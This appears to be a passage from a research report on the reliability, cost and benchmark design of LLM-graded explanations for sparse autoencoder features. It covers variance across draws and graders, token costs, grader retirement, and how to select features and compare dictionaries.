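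The best way to divide draws among graders depends on the variances. If the feature-by-grader variance were 0.0100 instead of 0.0025, one grader with 15 draws would give a reliability of 0.57, compared with 0.74 for three graders with five draws each. A pilot study should therefore estimate the variances first, although a pilot with three graders gives only a rough estimate of how much graders differ in general.

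The best choice also depends on what the score is for. A researcher who wants to publish one explanation per feature needs to know how good that explanation is, so every draw should keep that explanation and change only the texts. One draw of 100 texts and five draws of 20 then have the same reliability, 0.81 for one grader.

Like any ICC, a high value of $R$ doesn't rule out mistakes that all graders share.

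### What repetition costs

Paulo and colleagues published the number of tokens that each test needs. Converted to a single text, the figures are:

| Test | Input tokens | Of which a provider could cache | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 170 | 119 | 2.4 |
| Fuzzing | 196 | 142 | 2.5 |
| Simulation, cheapest form | 1,049 | 875 | 0.05 |

With three graders and five draws of 20 texts per feature, 250 features require 75,000 verdicts. Collecting them by detection would take about 13 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens. Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates imply prices of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70b and, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The design would cost about $4 if all three graders were priced like Llama, and $41 if they were priced like Claude. The 1,250 explanations would add about $0.25,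 based on Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $200 per million features.

Prices for some graders have since fallen much further. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At Chen's estimate of $58 for detection on 100,000 features with 100 texts each, the 75,000 verdicts would cost less than 50 cents. A model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for every five texts would add 15 million output tokens, which would cost $225 at $15 per million.

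Repeated grading is affordable for a few hundred features, but the cost becomes a problem for whole dictionaries. Running the same design on all 131,000 features of one Gemma 2 9b dictionary would cost about $2,300 at Llama's price, and running it on all 42 layers would cost almost $100,000. Researchers can use a sample to find out how many draws and graders are worth paying for before they score a full dictionary.

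### One standard pipeline or several

A shared pipeline would make scores from different papers easier to compare, but every comparison would share that pipeline's biases. For example, SAEBench's mix of texts favours explanations that lead the grader to reject most of the texts, and rerunning the benchmark can't reveal this bias. Reporting results separately for activating, random and near-miss texts would show how much a ranking depends on the mix.

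Fixed public items also become less useful over time. Researchers can tune their explainers to them, and new graders may have been trained on them. Chen notes that OpenAI's simulation data, public since 2023, may have been in Jev's training data. A benchmark could keep one set of items fixed, for comparison with old results, and draw a second set for each new edition. If a method did much better on the old items than on the new ones, that would suggest tuning or leaked data.

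Commercial graders do not stay available indefinitely. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 500 of the runs that Chen studied in February 2025, and Google shut the model down in June 2026, so nobody can repeat those runs now. But Neuronpedia had kept the grader's answer to every item, so Chen could still compare the grader with simple rules and other models.

When the makers of a benchmark have to replace its grader, they should have the old and new models grade the same items while both are available. They should also rescore a few old dictionaries. Chanin did something similar to check a new installation of SAEBench. One Gemma dictionary averaged 0.820 in the new runs, compared with a published score of 0.828. A gap that small could be chance, but a large one would have been a reason not to mix old and new scores.

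Open-weight graders avoid retirement because anyone can keep a copy. They can have other weaknesses, such as Gemma's unusable replies or Llama 3.1 8b's low simulation scores. Keeping the weights also doesn't guarantee the same scores, as the rerun of Llama 70b showed. A benchmark that used both a stored open model and a stronger commercial one would have some continuity without relying on the weaker grader alone.

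Another option is intruder detection, which uses no explanation and so removes the explainer and the wording as sources of variance. The choice of texts and the grader still matter, and the test can't show whether a published explanation is right, so it works best as an addition to explanation-based scoring. If a feature scores well in intruder detection but badly in detection, the texts probably have a recognisable pattern that the explanation fails to describe.

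### Choosing single features

Someone who wants to steer a model with ten features needs a reliable score for each of them. A high score from a single small draw is usually partly luck. Suppose the average score is 0.75 and the reliability is 0.52, as in the first row of the reliability table. A feature that scores 0.95 then has an expected true score of only

$$0.75 + 0.52 \times (0.95 - 0.75) \approx 0.85$$

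The remedy is to retest the best candidates on new texts and base the final choice only on the new scores. This also saves money. Screening 1,000 features with 20 verdicts each and retesting the best 100 with 300 verdicts each takes 50,000 verdicts, compared with 300,000 if every feature received 300. The first round will miss some good features, but that matters little to someone who needs only ten.

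Choosing between two explanations of the same feature can be even harder, because their scores are often close. Chen had Jev score 105 explanations of 49 features on two sets of texts. When Chen split each feature's texts in half, the top-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25% of the features on one set and 31% on the other. One of the sets had about ten texts per feature, and its scores were too noisy to show which explanation was better.

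However many draws and graders a benchmark uses, a researcher should still read some of a feature's near misses before using it, and test its effect on the output before steering with it.

### Comparing dictionaries

A benchmark can compare two dictionaries even if its scores for single features are unreliable. It needs to use the same pipeline for both, keep the number of active features per token similar, and repeat the complete run several times with new random seeds. The gap between the dictionaries should exceed the minimum reliable difference for that number of runs. Chanin switched off the reuse of stored activations between runs so that the runs would be fully independent.

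More runs with one grader can't show whether that grader favours one of the dictionaries. Suppose that the average from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.004 due to chance, and that graders differ in how they score a particular dictionary with a standard deviation of 0.010. With one grader and five runs per dictionary, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.004^2}{5} + 0.010^2\right)} \approx 0.014$$

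With three graders and only one run each, it is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.004^2}{3} + \frac{0.010^2}{3}\right)} \approx 0.009$$

Three runs with different graders would therefore be more informative than five runs with the same one. The value used here for the second variance is invented, but a benchmark could estimate the real one by having several graders score a few dozen dictionaries. The benchmark should report the gap for each grader as well as the average, so readers can see whether the order changes between graders.

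Showing that one SAE design is better than another requires training several SAEs of each design, because training also involves chance. Chanin suggests replacing the random choice of features with a reproducible one that carries over between training runs. This would make comparisons more precise, but Chanin also cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, so most features in one would have no counterpart in the other.
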